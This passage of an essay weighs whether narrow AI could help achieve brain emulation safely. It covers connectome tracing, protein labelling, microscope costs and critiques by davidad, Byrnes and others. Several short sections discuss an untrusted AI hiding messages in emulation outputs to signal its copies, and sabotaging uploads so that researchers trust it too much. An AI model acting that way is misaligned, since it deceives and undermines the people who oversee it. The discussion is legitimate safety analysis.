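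Yudkowsky's third worry was that the distinguisher might always win. Any simulation that runs much faster than a brain has to simplify something, and an equally clever distinguisher might always find the simplification. If the simulation rounded its numbers recognisably, for example, the distinguisher could reject a sane upload and a psychotic one with equal confidence, so the test wouldn't show which was which. He thought this repairable, "but perhaps not trivially so".

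Christiano agreed that this last problem was a big one. In his answer on Arbital, he called it the more real version of the point that perfect simulation is impossible, and said it partly explained why adversarial networks were so finicky to train. The problem applies only to some processes. A simulation that outputs a single yes or no has almost no room for a telltale flaw, but an upload doing years of research would produce far more output and so have more room for one.

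He then raised the opposite problem, that a bad simulation might fool even an equally smart distinguisher. In his example, which he called a dumb one, the modeller hid a message in the simulation's output so well that no distinguisher could find it. The simulation would pass, even though it would be a poor one because the original person was not sending secret messages.

I would not call the example dumb when the modeller is an AI that nobody trusts.

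Such an AI could pass instructions to its own copies or to anyone else through emulations that everyone believed were the original researchers. Each of the tests is much better at catching honest mistakes than sabotage.

### Would AI already have overtaken people?

In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), another post in which Critch argues against planning pivotal acts, readers wondered whether any such act was feasible. One mentioned the idea of uploading well-meaning people to think for 1,000 subjective years. The commenter recalled someone from MIRI arguing that this was unworkable, but was unsure of the reasons.

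Another reader gave what they called the standard counterargument, that AI will already exceed people by the time anyone can run uploads, because running human minds is a lower bound on what AI can do. The AI will then "foom", or improve itself explosively fast, and the uploads will arrive too late.

Part of the argument is that a computer able to run a person can presumably run something smarter, and rival projects could buy the same computers. But those projects would still need to know what program to run. By the 2026 memo's estimate, clusters large enough for one emulation already exist, yet nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. So hardware alone does not determine whether emulation or something smarter comes first.

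The other part of the objection is about the AI that makes the uploads possible. That AI must outperform people at something, but AlphaFold does too and is harmless. The objection is much more serious for a single AI that has to outperform people at scanning, neuroscience and computer design together.

One reader in the thread replied that a second limited AI could design a nanofactory to make ultra-fast computers, so the project would not have to wait for the world's hardware to improve. This would avoid the delay but require an AI that can build nanosystems, which Yudkowsky considers dangerous for its engineering ability alone. The same reader thought that getting a limited AI to do neuroscience well was the harder problem, and found the whole scenario of one laboratory far ahead of all the others "kind of silly". Another reader agreed that an AI competent enough at neuroscience would have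 to be pretty general. Neither gave much of an argument for this, though whether the AI would be safe depends heavily on it.

The readers also looked for ways to avoid needing an AI neuroscientist. One was to train ordinary machine-learning systems to imitate the activity of various parts of the brain, and to assemble "pseudo-uploads" from them. These would be easier to make than uploads but much less attractive, since a system that imitates a person's brain activity may not share that person's values in situations outside its training.

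A more interesting suggestion was that a limited AGI might build a nanotechnological scanner that would do the learning itself. The scanner would practise on living tissue from outside the brain, or perhaps on very small brains, until it had learned to upload tissue in general. People would then test it on increasingly complex animals and finally use it on humans, without the AGI taking part. The emulations would be inefficient, and the reader who proposed this feared the method would come too late anyway.

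This plan would produce evidence at every stage, and the people carrying it out would not have to trust the AGI about anything they could check in a mouse. But animal tests cannot reveal every fault that might appear in a human upload. A mouse upload might run mazes perfectly while the same method, applied to a person, damaged language or moral judgement. The plan also requires an AGI that can design nanotechnology, so it makes the neuroscience safer but does not make the AGI passively safe.

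### An AI that may not think about people

If brain emulation needs a capable AI, perhaps its makers could withhold the knowledge that would make it dangerous. A commenter on the forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* suggested hiding enough about the physical world and human biology from a narrow AI that it could not model the world well enough to take over, and using only those of its solutions that people could test. Testing the solutions is sensible. Withholding knowledge may work for an AI that proves theorems, but an AI cannot work out how human neurons behave without information about human biology.

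It is no easier to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion", as people have proposed. Arbital's *Limited AGI* responds with the point behind the red and blue cars example, that a general AI's abilities don't sit in separate modules that its makers could turn down.

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, an AI that is not allowed to model minds in detail, has the restriction best suited to emulation. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* gives two reasons for this restriction besides preventing mindcrime and manipulation. An AI that cannot model minds might find it harder to improve itself, and it would not spend time imagining distant superintelligences that might try to influence it.

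There are two broad ways to build an AI that is limited in how it models minds. The first is to have it recognise when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switch to a class of models known to be safe. The second is to give it fixed, well-understood algorithms and shape it to be bad at modelling people. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the AI could think about it. If the AI asked to model something new every second and each request took five minutes to check, 300 people would have to be checking at any moment.

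Yudkowsky's proposed restriction is compatible with the task only if his local test works. An AI that can certify uploads by looking at pairs of columns does not need to model a whole mind. If columns are not enough, the AI has to study whole brains, which the restriction forbids, so it cannot do the job.

Even if the local test works, the ban is fragile. Arbital describes a general difficulty with forbidding an AI to model people: the next best model it is allowed to use may secretly encode a person, even if it was approved as a model of gravity. Emulation would hardly need such concealment, because approved models of neurons and synapses, wired together according to a scan of somebody's brain, are a model of that person's mind. Only the AI's obedience, or its makers' care in keeping whole-brain scans away from it, would stop it from assembling such a model.

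Christiano objected to the idea on other grounds. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for safety, and he doubted that the ban would make the problem much easier. He wrote on Arbital that he found it hard to imagine more or less controlling an AI and then getting into trouble because it started thinking about people. He called that "a super scary bug" and a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm in another way. This is a good objection to relying on the ban alone, but a second barrier can be worth having even when its failure would mean that the first had failed too.

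### Harmful whatever it wanted

None of these restrictions makes the AI passively safe in the sense Yudkowsky meant. A behaviorist genie that can invent and deploy molecular nanotechnology could do enormous harm without understanding people. Arbital's entry says the genie's makers would still have to solve most of the problems of building a safe task AGI, including corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction from its operators. Yudkowsky's argument is about as strong as it can be for this version of the single AI, given that no such machine exists.

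It also avoids his most doubtful step. He has trouble showing that an AI able to do hard science would pursue goals of its own, but an AI that can design nanosystems is not passively safe whether or not it has goals.

The argument is weaker if the AI can manage without nanotechnology. Suppose it designs better versions of ordinary microscopes, works out the structure-to-function map and leaves people to run the uploads on ordinary chips. It might still do great harm through deliberate sabotage. For example, it could make the uploaded researchers slightly too willing to trust it, and three healthy volunteers would not expose that. But this kind of sabotage takes more skill than honest work. The AI needs to know how neurons behave to build a faithful upload, but to build one that is sane, brilliant and subtly too trusting, it would also need to know which changes to those neurons produce trust.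 An AI that had learned only from small pieces of tissue might not know this.

Whether such an AI could be passively safe depends on how general its scientific ability must be to find the map. If it needs to invent new concepts across chemistry, physiology and computing, most of what Yudkowsky fears about general AI applies to it. But much of that breadth is needed only because one AI is given every job.

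## Which parts of emulation could narrow AI systems solve?

The decomposition reply to Yudkowsky is that no single AI has to do every job, because emulation divides into separate problems and passively safe systems can solve the ones people can't. One program could trace neurons through images, another could predict how a piece of tissue will behave, and a third could improve a lens. People would choose the problems, check the answers and combine the results.

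The strongest version of the reply doesn't depend on making any AI obedient. A program that traces outlines in greyscale images doesn't need to learn that people exist, and if its training goes wrong, it draws bad outlines. Yudkowsky may well be right that an AI able to deliver emulation by itself would be dangerous, but this plan doesn't involve building one.

In the earlier notation, suppose the task *T* consists of parts *T*₁ to *T*ₙ. Yudkowsky's claim about a single AI is that *c(T)* > *d*. The reply requires only that, for every part,

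*c(Tᵢ)* ≤ max(*h*, *d*),

so that each part is within reach of either people or a safe system. Both claims can be true together. But one part beyond the reach of both would defeat the reply, and fitting the parts together counts as a part.

### What AlphaFold had to work with

The best precedent is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. The target was clear, since a program had to take the sequence and return the position of every atom. Data was plentiful because experimenters had measured some 170,000 structures and put them in a public database. Predictions were also easy to check. The organisers of a regular contest collected structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, asked for predictions, and compared the two.

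The check was easy only because other people had already measured the proteins, which can take months for a single one. Each stage of emulation would similarly need a large set of answers that take a lot of work to obtain, but that already exist or could be collected.

### A plan for uploads, and where AI would help first

In 2023, David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* he ranked the work by how soon AI could speed it up. Turning images into connectomes was first, and deep learning had been accelerating that since 2017. Modelling a nervous system's activity from its connectome was second, followed by getting more out of each image, and then engineering the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue. Planning the manufacture of the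 microscopes and handling breakdowns and repairs was last. He thought automating this last step would take something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without human help.

The ranking leaves out labelling the proteins in neurons' membranes, which was the step davidad thought most likely to sink the plan. With that added, there are six stages:

| Stage | Input | Output | Check |
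|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Aligned images of brain slices | The shape of every neuron and the position of its synapses | Compare with neurons that people have traced |
| Labelling | Brain tissue and chemical tags | The density of each important protein across the membranes | Compare with electrical measurements of the same cells |
| Structure-to-function map | A labelled connectome | Equations for how the tissue behaves | Predict recordings held back from training |
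| Faster imaging | Prepared tissue and limited microscope time | Images sharp enough to trace | Image the same tissue slowly and compare |
| Microscope engineering | A required speed, sharpness and price | A working design | Build one and measure it |
| Manufacture | A design and a budget | Thousands of working microscopes | Test each one on a standard sample |

All six parts have a clear, checkable output, which is encouraging. They differ much more in how many measured answers exist and how much it costs to measure another.

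### Following an axon through 50,000 images

An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, can run for a millimetre or much further. At 20 nanometres per slice, one millimetre spans 50,000 images. A program that follows the axon correctly from one image to the next 99.999% of the time has about a 39% chance of making an error in that millimetre. The error either splits one neuron in two or merges two neurons into one, and a human proofreader has to find it.

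Narrow AI has done more at this stage than at any other. Google's flood-filling networks start from a single pixel and spread to every pixel that belongs to the same object. The company's newer system, PATHFINDER, generates many ways of joining the neuron fragments, then uses a second model to identify which results look like real neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that PATHFINDER makes proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images.

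This could make mapping a mouse brain much cheaper. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Making the proofreading 84 times cheaper would reduce its cost to $83–250 million and the cost of the whole map to roughly $280–550 million. Zanichelli and colleagues give a lower figure for proofreading, "upwards of $1 billion", so the saving might be smaller. An AI that could not conceivably take over the world would have reduced the cost of a mouse connectome to that of an ordinary large scientific project.

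A human connectome would be much harder to produce. The largest finished map by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the result of a decade-long partnership. It contains 166,700 neurons, and MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* estimates that it took 44 person-years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million person-years. Much of the fly work predates the best current software, but an 84-fold saving would still leave 270,000 person-years. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, that would cost about $5 billion. Human neurons are also larger and harder to trace than a fly's, so the true figure would probably be higher.

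Still, nothing about the remaining work suggests that it needs a different kind of AI. Proofreaders produce training data every time they correct a neuron. *Autoproof* (2025), which describes a system for automating some of their work, notes that projects typically leave much of this data unused. Programmers can also generate synthetic neurons, and Januszewski and Jain report that adding these to PATHFINDER's training made the system faster and more accurate.

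Researchers can also check a trace without looking at its shape. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as conventional single-colour methods in part of a mouse's brain. Getting the viruses into nearly every neuron is difficult, because one of the better ones for injecting into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells.

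### The proteins in the membrane

A perfect tracing would still leave out most of the chemistry. Davidad thinks an emulation can ignore a good deal of it because thinking is fast. People react in fractions of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further, so any other fast signaling must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so fast thinking must depend on the synapses and membranes, and the rest of the cell can be left out.

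Membranes are full of different proteins, which turn chemical signals into electrical ones and shape the pulses that follow. Davidad expected at least dozens of kinds to matter, and an emulation would need data on how densely each was packed at each point. He put the chance that these proteins would be a blocker at about 70%, and the chance for glia, the brain's main cells besides neurons, at about 30%. One reader objected that most of what we care about in a person isn't their three-second reactions. That seems right, and slower chemistry could easily matter for memory even if it doesn't matter for catching a ball.

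Chemists have two main ways to label many proteins in the same tissue. They can attach one set of fluorescent tags, photograph the tissue, wash the tags out and repeat with another set, if the tissue survives the repeated washing. Or they can combine several dyes in each tag to give each kind of protein its own colour code. Davidad admitted that chemistry was his weakness and that he wasn't sure how plausible the second method was.

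By 2025 researchers had used the washing method to see more than 20 proteins in one specimen of mouse brain. They have labelled far fewer molecules across whole brains. Fish1, a larval zebrafish map released by laboratories at Harvard University, has 187,053 cell bodies and two molecular labels, which together mark about 41,000 cells. Those labels show which chemical a neuron uses to signal, but not how many receptors are at each of its synapses.

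A narrow AI can't learn to predict protein densities until somebody has measured many of them, but those measurements might not have to cover the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method called LICONN, which images both the structure of brain tissue and a few of its synaptic proteins. Its inventors trained a program to predict where the proteins were from the structure alone, and its predictions were highly accurate on tissue that wasn't in its training data. If that worked for all the important proteins, a project could label small samples from every region of the brain and use the program to predict the rest.

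Davidad hoped for something of this kind, which he called a "Rosetta stone", but he doubted that shape would reveal enough. He thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the relative densities of receptors at different synapses, and synapses of the same shape might differ in receptor density. The size of a synapse may indicate its density, but LICONN has not settled this, because finding a synaptic protein is easier than counting receptors.

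### From wiring to firing

Davidad ranked the structure-to-function map second, as a mathematical modelling problem needing a bit more structure than deep learning usually provides. Much better data for it have arrived since. In 1979 Francis Crick gave an example of an impossible request: the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons. Chen (2026), in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, recalls the remark while presenting something close to it. The team recorded activity throughout a zebrafish larva's brain as the animal responded to what it saw, then sliced and imaged the same brain, and matched activity to wiring for most of its neurons. (The whole brain is less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre, so Crick is still partly safe.)

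Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* gives outside researchers access to a dataset of this kind, with about 140,000 neurons and their connections. Proofreaders are spending about 35 person-years on it. AlphaFold learned from solved examples that were also laborious to produce. A program could predict the firing from the wiring, and researchers could test its predictions against recordings withheld from its training.

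Most existing programs do an easier task, which is to forecast what neurons will do next from what they have just done. ZAPBench, a public test of such forecasts, uses two hours of recordings from 71,721 zebrafish neurons. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes an AI that wrote forecasting programs for this test. The AI did not have the fish's wiring diagram, so one of its programs learned a substitute from the recorded activity. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) presents another forecaster, which also predicts the animal's behaviour.

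A good forecast of this kind is useful, but an upload needs more. The forecaster starts with a living brain's recent activity, whereas someone emulating a sliced and scanned brain has only the slices. The emulation also has to get the causes right. Suppose two neurons, A and B, always fire together, and a third neuron responds with a strength of 2. A recording cannot show whether A contributes 2 and B nothing, or whether each contributes 1. The two models make the same predictions until A fires alone. Experimenters can find out which model is right by using light to stimulate A alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulation will need a great deal of such data.

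Wiring seems to carry a lot of information. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fruit-fly neurons controlling a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model walks and grooms itself even though it uses a very simple equation for each neuron. It cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its synapses.

Those rules are harder to find, but researchers have made a start. A team led by Columbia University combined the connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other evidence to produce what Januszewski and Jain call the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

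Nobody can supply the recordings for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because light scatters in deep tissue. They propose learning the map in worms, flies and fish, then applying it to larger brains. AlphaFold also had to predict cases nobody had measured, but it learned from proteins and was tested on proteins. A program trained on fish and applied to a person would be extrapolating much further, with far fewer ways to detect its errors. Stanford researchers announced in November 2026 that they would train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible.

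Davidad's answer was to use organoids, which are small, lab-grown clumps of human neurons. An organoid can be thin enough for a microscope to record all its neurons while they are alive. Researchers could then slice it, scan it, and have a program try to reproduce the recorded activity from the scan. They could repeat this with thousands of organoids. That would give a narrow system almost everything AlphaFold had, and it seems the most promising idea in the plan.

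An organoid would not be a complete test, because it has no behaviour to compare with its emulation, whereas a worm can at least be tested on whether it still remembers where it found food. One participant in davidad's dialogue also thought that some processes might appear only in whole brains. So a narrow system could probably learn how small pieces of human tissue behave, but it is much less certain that this would be enough to emulate a person.

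### The bill for 600,000 microscopes

The remaining three stages involve imaging a whole human brain with microscopes. Davidad's main method is expansion microscopy, in which technicians embed tissue in a gel that swells in water. The gel expands the tissue as it swells, making details that were too small for an ordinary light microscope large enough to see.

In the dialogue, he worked out the cost on the spot. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them by a factor of 11 in each direction multiplies the volume by 11³, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second. The job therefore takes

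1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.

Finishing in ten years, or about 3.2 × 10⁸ seconds, would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, excluding research and staff.

The cost of imaging depends heavily on how fast the microscopes work. If each one worked ten times as fast, the project would need 60,000 of them and spend $12 billion, saving $108 billion. It could instead buy all 600,000 and finish the imaging in one year.

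LICONN may already provide part of that gain. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, it images about 40 cubic micrometres of original tissue per second, compared with about 7.5 in davidad's estimate. At that rate, finishing the imaging in ten years would take a little over 100,000 microscopes. LICONN's inventors used a standard, fairly inexpensive microscope and made no great effort to be fast. However, davidad's estimate allows for photographing the tissue only once. If technicians had to wash in ten successive sets of protein tags and photograph the tissue each time, the extra work would cancel a tenfold gain in speed and bring the cost back to $120 billion.

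AI could help by deciding where to look. A microscope might scan everything quickly and return only to the places where the tracing program's results were uncertain. Davidad compared this to computational photography, in which software produces a better picture from the same light. The problem is well suited to a narrow system because the training data would be easy to produce. A laboratory can scan a block of tissue slowly, throw away most of the measurements, and check whether the program makes the right decisions without them.

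X-rays offer a larger saving. They penetrate much thicker pieces of tissue, and davidad put their current scanning time at 600 seconds per cubic millimetre. He assumed that further research would make scanning ten times faster. Scanning 1.9 cubic metres of expanded tissue would then take roughly 3,000 years on one beamline, an imaging station at a particle accelerator. Finishing in ten years would require 300 beamlines at about $10 million each, or $3 billion.

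SYNAPSE, a group of about ten facilities that plans to map a human brain with X-rays, has already reached the speed davidad assumed, one cubic millimetre per minute, and aims to go 12 times faster. But it aims to locate cells and has no plans to image synapses. Davidad's plan needs the same speed on expanded tissue, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe combining X-ray imaging with tissue expansion at that scale as a theoretical proposal. Estimates of scanning time also vary widely. Another researcher estimated that scanning the entire brain would take about one year, which davidad considered optimistic.

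The more serious problem is that X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of tag, so the $3 billion plan works only if a neuron's shape reveals its protein densities. Much of the $117 billion difference in cost between the two plans depends on whether it does. A narrow AI trained on a modest amount of labelled tissue could provide much of the answer.

### Building them

The engineering looks manageable without much help from AI. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a microscope called ExA-SPIM, which costs roughly $175,000–250,000 and can image an expanded mouse brain in a day. Its images are too blurred for tracing every neuron, so its developers are working on a custom lens. Narrow AI is well suited to designing a lens, because a computer can simulate how light will pass through it. It is less suited to designing an entire automated line that expands, slices, mounts and images tissue, because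 that involves chemistry, optics and machinery at once. But people already design such lines, and an engineer can test one by running it.

The same goes for manufacture. Davidad ranked it last because it would be so hard for an AI to do alone, but that matters only if the AI has no human help. Companies already run factories of the necessary size. One participant calculated that 600,000 microscopes, at one per square metre, would fill a square about 780 metres on each side, and another compared this with Tesla's factory in Nevada.

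Prices would also fall as production grew. Suppose the price falls by 20% each time the total number of microscopes built doubles. If manufacturers had already built 1,000 light-sheet microscopes at $200,000 each, reaching 600,000 would take about nine more doublings, and the last ones would cost about 13% as much. Counting from one microscope would give 19 doublings and a final price of 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4% of the original, but this is too optimistic because $200,000 is not the price of the first light-sheet microscope. Even at 13%, mass production might save as much money as a tenfold gain in speed would, without any AI.

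### Too expensive is different from too hard

Yudkowsky argues that a weak AI is no use for a pivotal act, because people don't need AI for an act they can already perform, and an AI that can perform an act beyond human ability is dangerous.

People know how to do a large part of emulation, but it would take too much labor. In early reconstructions, for example, people traced neurons by hand, at an average of 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, tracing a human brain would take one person about 480 million working years. A tracing program lets people finish the job, and it doesn't need to be better than a patient person at understanding brains.

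The limit of what people can do, *h*, depends on money as well as time. Suppose a government will spend $12 billion on imaging over ten years. Emulation is beyond its reach if the imaging costs $120 billion, but not if it costs $12 billion. A program that picks out which parts of an image a microscope can skip might make that difference. It would be decisive for the project yet far below the danger threshold *d*, and the argument doesn't cover such cases. These cases are also less troubling than the fast AI researcher considered earlier, because a fast tracing program would produce a wiring diagram rather than nanotechnology.

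Yudkowsky could reply that if money is the only obstacle, a rich enough government could emulate a brain without AI, so emulation would fail his condition that people can't already do it. This is technically correct, but he set the condition because he thinks people need a powerful AI to save them, and it would be very good news if they only needed a larger budget. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so nobody has tried very hard yet.

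Savings at one stage are soon limited by the cost of the others. In the mouse estimate, proofreading accounts for at least 95% of the total cost. Once proofreading becomes 84 times cheaper, it accounts for between a quarter and a half of what remains, so making it free would at best halve the remaining cost. A weak AI that excels at only one stage therefore can't make emulation cheap. That would take several such AIs, covering the expensive stages.

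The case for narrow AI is also much stronger for some stages than for others. Tracing and imaging are mostly just slow and expensive, and people know how to do the engineering and manufacture. But nobody yet knows how to label the proteins or find a map that works for humans. Organoids and small labelled samples might turn both into problems like the one AlphaFold solved, but somebody would first have to discover which proteins, cells and processes an emulation can safely leave out.

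## Does the remaining work need a strong general AI?

Even if narrow systems can trace the neurons, predict the protein densities and fit equations to thousands of organoids, somebody still has to choose which problems to give them, work out why a simulation failed, and notice when the scan has missed something important. Nobody has a database of measured answers for these jobs, so nobody can train a program to do them the way DeepMind trained AlphaFold. If these jobs need a strong general AI, the decomposition reply only postpones Yudkowsky's problem until the end of the project.

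Scientists do this kind of work every day, so people can do it in principle. But they might not do it well enough, and they might stop doing it themselves once an AI could do it faster.

### When the simulation and the tissue disagree

One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, apparently Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation with Bostrom, described how a researcher would debug a simulation. She records living tissue, scans it, simulates it, and finds that the simulation disagrees with the recording. She looks for faults in the simulator, then the scan, then the recording. If all three are sound, the tissue may be using something that nobody measured. He thought AI assistants could speed up every check and run many at once, but he expected that answering "what am I missing" would take intelligence at the human level or beyond, with a deep understanding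 of the field.

Another participant replied that it matters how often the question comes up. Suppose one round of research takes 100 days, and ten of them go on working out what is missing. If AI made the other 90 days of work twenty times as fast, the round would take 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 days, and the project would move almost seven times as fast without any AI that could do the hard part. (This is generous, since living tissue won't grow twenty times as fast for anybody.)

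### A good fit can hide a missing cause

A researcher who sees a disagreement at least knows that something is wrong. The same participant was more afraid of false agreement. He pictured endless fiddling with parameters, and optimization that might "hide bad models by really good fits of floppy biological systems". A biological model has so many adjustable parameters that a program can often find values that match the data even when the model leaves out a real cause.

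Suppose a neuron's response to a signal has a strength of 3, of which 2 comes from its synapses and 1 from a slow chemical in the surrounding fluid. Nobody has measured the chemical, and its level stays constant through every recording session. A program that fits a model of the synapses alone will give them a strength of 3. The model will match the recordings perfectly, including any the researchers held back for testing. When the chemical drains away at night, the real response falls to 2 but the emulation's stays at 3, which is 50% too strong.

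Statisticians call the general problem identifiability. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) separates two versions of it: whether anyone could learn a model's parameters in principle, and whether the available data are good enough to do so in practice. Like the earlier pair of neurons that always fired together, this neuron has the first, more serious problem, so more afternoon recordings would not help. A single night-time recording might, but only someone who suspected that the time of day mattered would think to make one. The participant wanted identifiability for explanations as well as for parameters, and he said in 2023 that AI agents short of AGI had not yet proved useful for this.

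### Testing on a known answer

Davidad's remedy, testing on an organoid, would expose many faults early and cheaply. It would be worse at exposing a missing cause of the kind just described, because an organoid in a dish has no day-night cycle, no hormones from a body and no signals from other brain regions. If a chemical never varies in the dish, an emulation that omits it can still pass every test.

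One participant pointed out that almost any network of neurons with feedback will oscillate. An emulation might therefore reproduce an organoid's rhythms without getting anything important right.

Sandberg suggested another check, which he called the "neural pretty printer". Researchers would take an artificial neural network that performs a known computation and convert it into a model of spiking neurons using the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how a neuron's voltage changes. They would then fold the model into a three-dimensional shape like real tissue and simulate scanning it, including the blurring and losses of a real microscope. Finally, they would test whether the project's software could recover the original network from the scan.

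Here the researchers know the right answer exactly and can produce as many examples as they like, so this is also good training material for narrow AI. But the fake tissue contains only the biology its designers thought of. If they don't know that a chemical matters, they'll leave it out, and the software will pass the test without being able to find it. One team could make the test harder by hiding an extra mechanism in the tissue without telling the team that has to decode it. That would at least measure how well people or AI systems notice that something is missing.

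Researchers may also be able to detect a missing cause before they know what it is. A participant gave the example of cosmologists, who use the amounts of light elements left over from the early universe to narrow down which elementary particles can exist. Neuroscientists might similarly use the behaviour that known variables don't explain to estimate how many hidden variables a piece of tissue must contain. He thought such experiments would be valuable but much harder than simulation, and as far as he knew, they were still uncommon.

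### Byrnes's case for understanding the brain first

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody will upload a brain without knowing what its machinery is for. That knowledge makes it easier to notice when a part is missing. He wrote the post the day after the dialogue appeared, mainly as a reply to it.

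Byrnes contrasts two kinds of finished emulation. If engineers simply copied the neurons, the program would be an enormous list of numbered neurons, with each one's properties and connections. If they first worked out what the brain's parts do, the program would look more like complicated machine-learning code, with variables named things like "value function" and "prediction error" and huge tables of numbers holding one person's memories and beliefs. Byrnes wishes the simple copy would work, because nobody could easily modify it to make something more dangerous, but he doesn't think it will.

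His best example is breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Even after researchers had worked out what questions to ask, it took them about twenty years to explain this from the properties of the neurons. No synapses or electrical junctions link these cells, so even a perfect connectome would not show how they coordinate. According to the model that finally reproduced the pulses, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals drift through the surrounding fluid.

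In another example, from memory, an animal that eats something and feels sick a few hours later will learn to avoid that food, but it won't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum, whose 2015 work Byrnes cites, found two chemical processes in the cortex that seem to explain this. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One subsides after three hours and the other after eight. A scientist who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds could not make sense of her data.

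Byrnes also quotes a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, on the circuit that controls a lobster's stomach. The circuit has about thirty neurons and biologists have long known its wiring, yet decades of experiments and computer modelling have not fully explained what it does. Byrnes says he hasn't checked this example himself. Those biologists knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, so they could tell when a model was wrong. An uploading project that doesn't know what most of the brain's circuits are for couldn't check its models that way.

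### Replies to Byrnes

Hanson argues the opposite in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes at length. The brain's main job is to process signals, and evolution had good reason to make that processing robust. Hanson therefore expects the parts of a cell that carry signals to be mostly isolated from the rest of its chemistry. Artificial ears already work without copying everything in a biological ear. The oxytocin neurons are a difficult case for his view, because their signals travelled by a route that nobody thought carried signals. He also predicts only that people will understand the signalling of individual brain cells "within a millennium at the most", which may well be right but is too loose to be much use to a project trying to beat AGI.

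A better reply is that Byrnes chose his examples because they are strange. They show that the brain contains hidden mechanisms, but not that a researcher's work depends on many of them. An uploaded researcher would not need the mechanisms involved in breastfeeding, for instance. Byrnes expects this objection and suggests that ordinary thinking has similar mechanisms. For example, it seems easier to recall an idea you were considering three hours ago than one you last considered yesterday. But he could not find the paper he remembered on the subject, so his evidence is weakest for ordinary thinking, which an uploaded researcher would need most.

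One reader of the post concluded that, because researchers had failed to emulate the worm *C. elegans*, nobody should expect human emulation before an AI with superhuman ability in neurology. Byrnes thought this went too far. Davidad had worked on emulating the worm and was still hopeful about emulating humans, so the failure could hardly be decisive.

Another reader proposed avoiding most of the neuroscience. In this "lo-fi" version, researchers would fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, build a simulated mouse with an artificial neural network for a brain, and train the network until the simulated mouse behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. This would leave researchers much less to discover, but it would also remove the main reason for trusting an upload. Like the pseudo-uploads discussed earlier, the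 network could behave unpredictably outside its training. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI raised this worry about a similar idea in the dialogue.

Byrnes agrees with his opponents that the first step is to measure a human connectome, and he thinks this is the hard, slow and expensive part. Narrow AI is therefore useful whoever is right. He disagrees about the last stage, which he thinks requires building a theory of the brain rather than fitting a function.

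That theory may be small enough to finish. Byrnes doubts that the brain has more than hundreds or low thousands of distinct functional parts, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify them along with the rest of the body. If there were 1,000 parts, and each took one team 20 years, as the milk reflex did, the total would be 20,000 team-years, which a thousand teams could finish in two decades. People could do that, but it is much less clear whether they could do it before somebody builds a catastrophic AI, so they would be strongly tempted to use AI for the theory too.

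### How good is AI at choosing experiments?

AI systems have become much better at some of this work since 2023. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results when given a problem. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested could only describe experiments. A separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

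They also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and kept the best human attempt. Their main measure is the amount of computing the experts needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the best experts. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human. Since December 2025, the best models' results on this measure have doubled about every three months.

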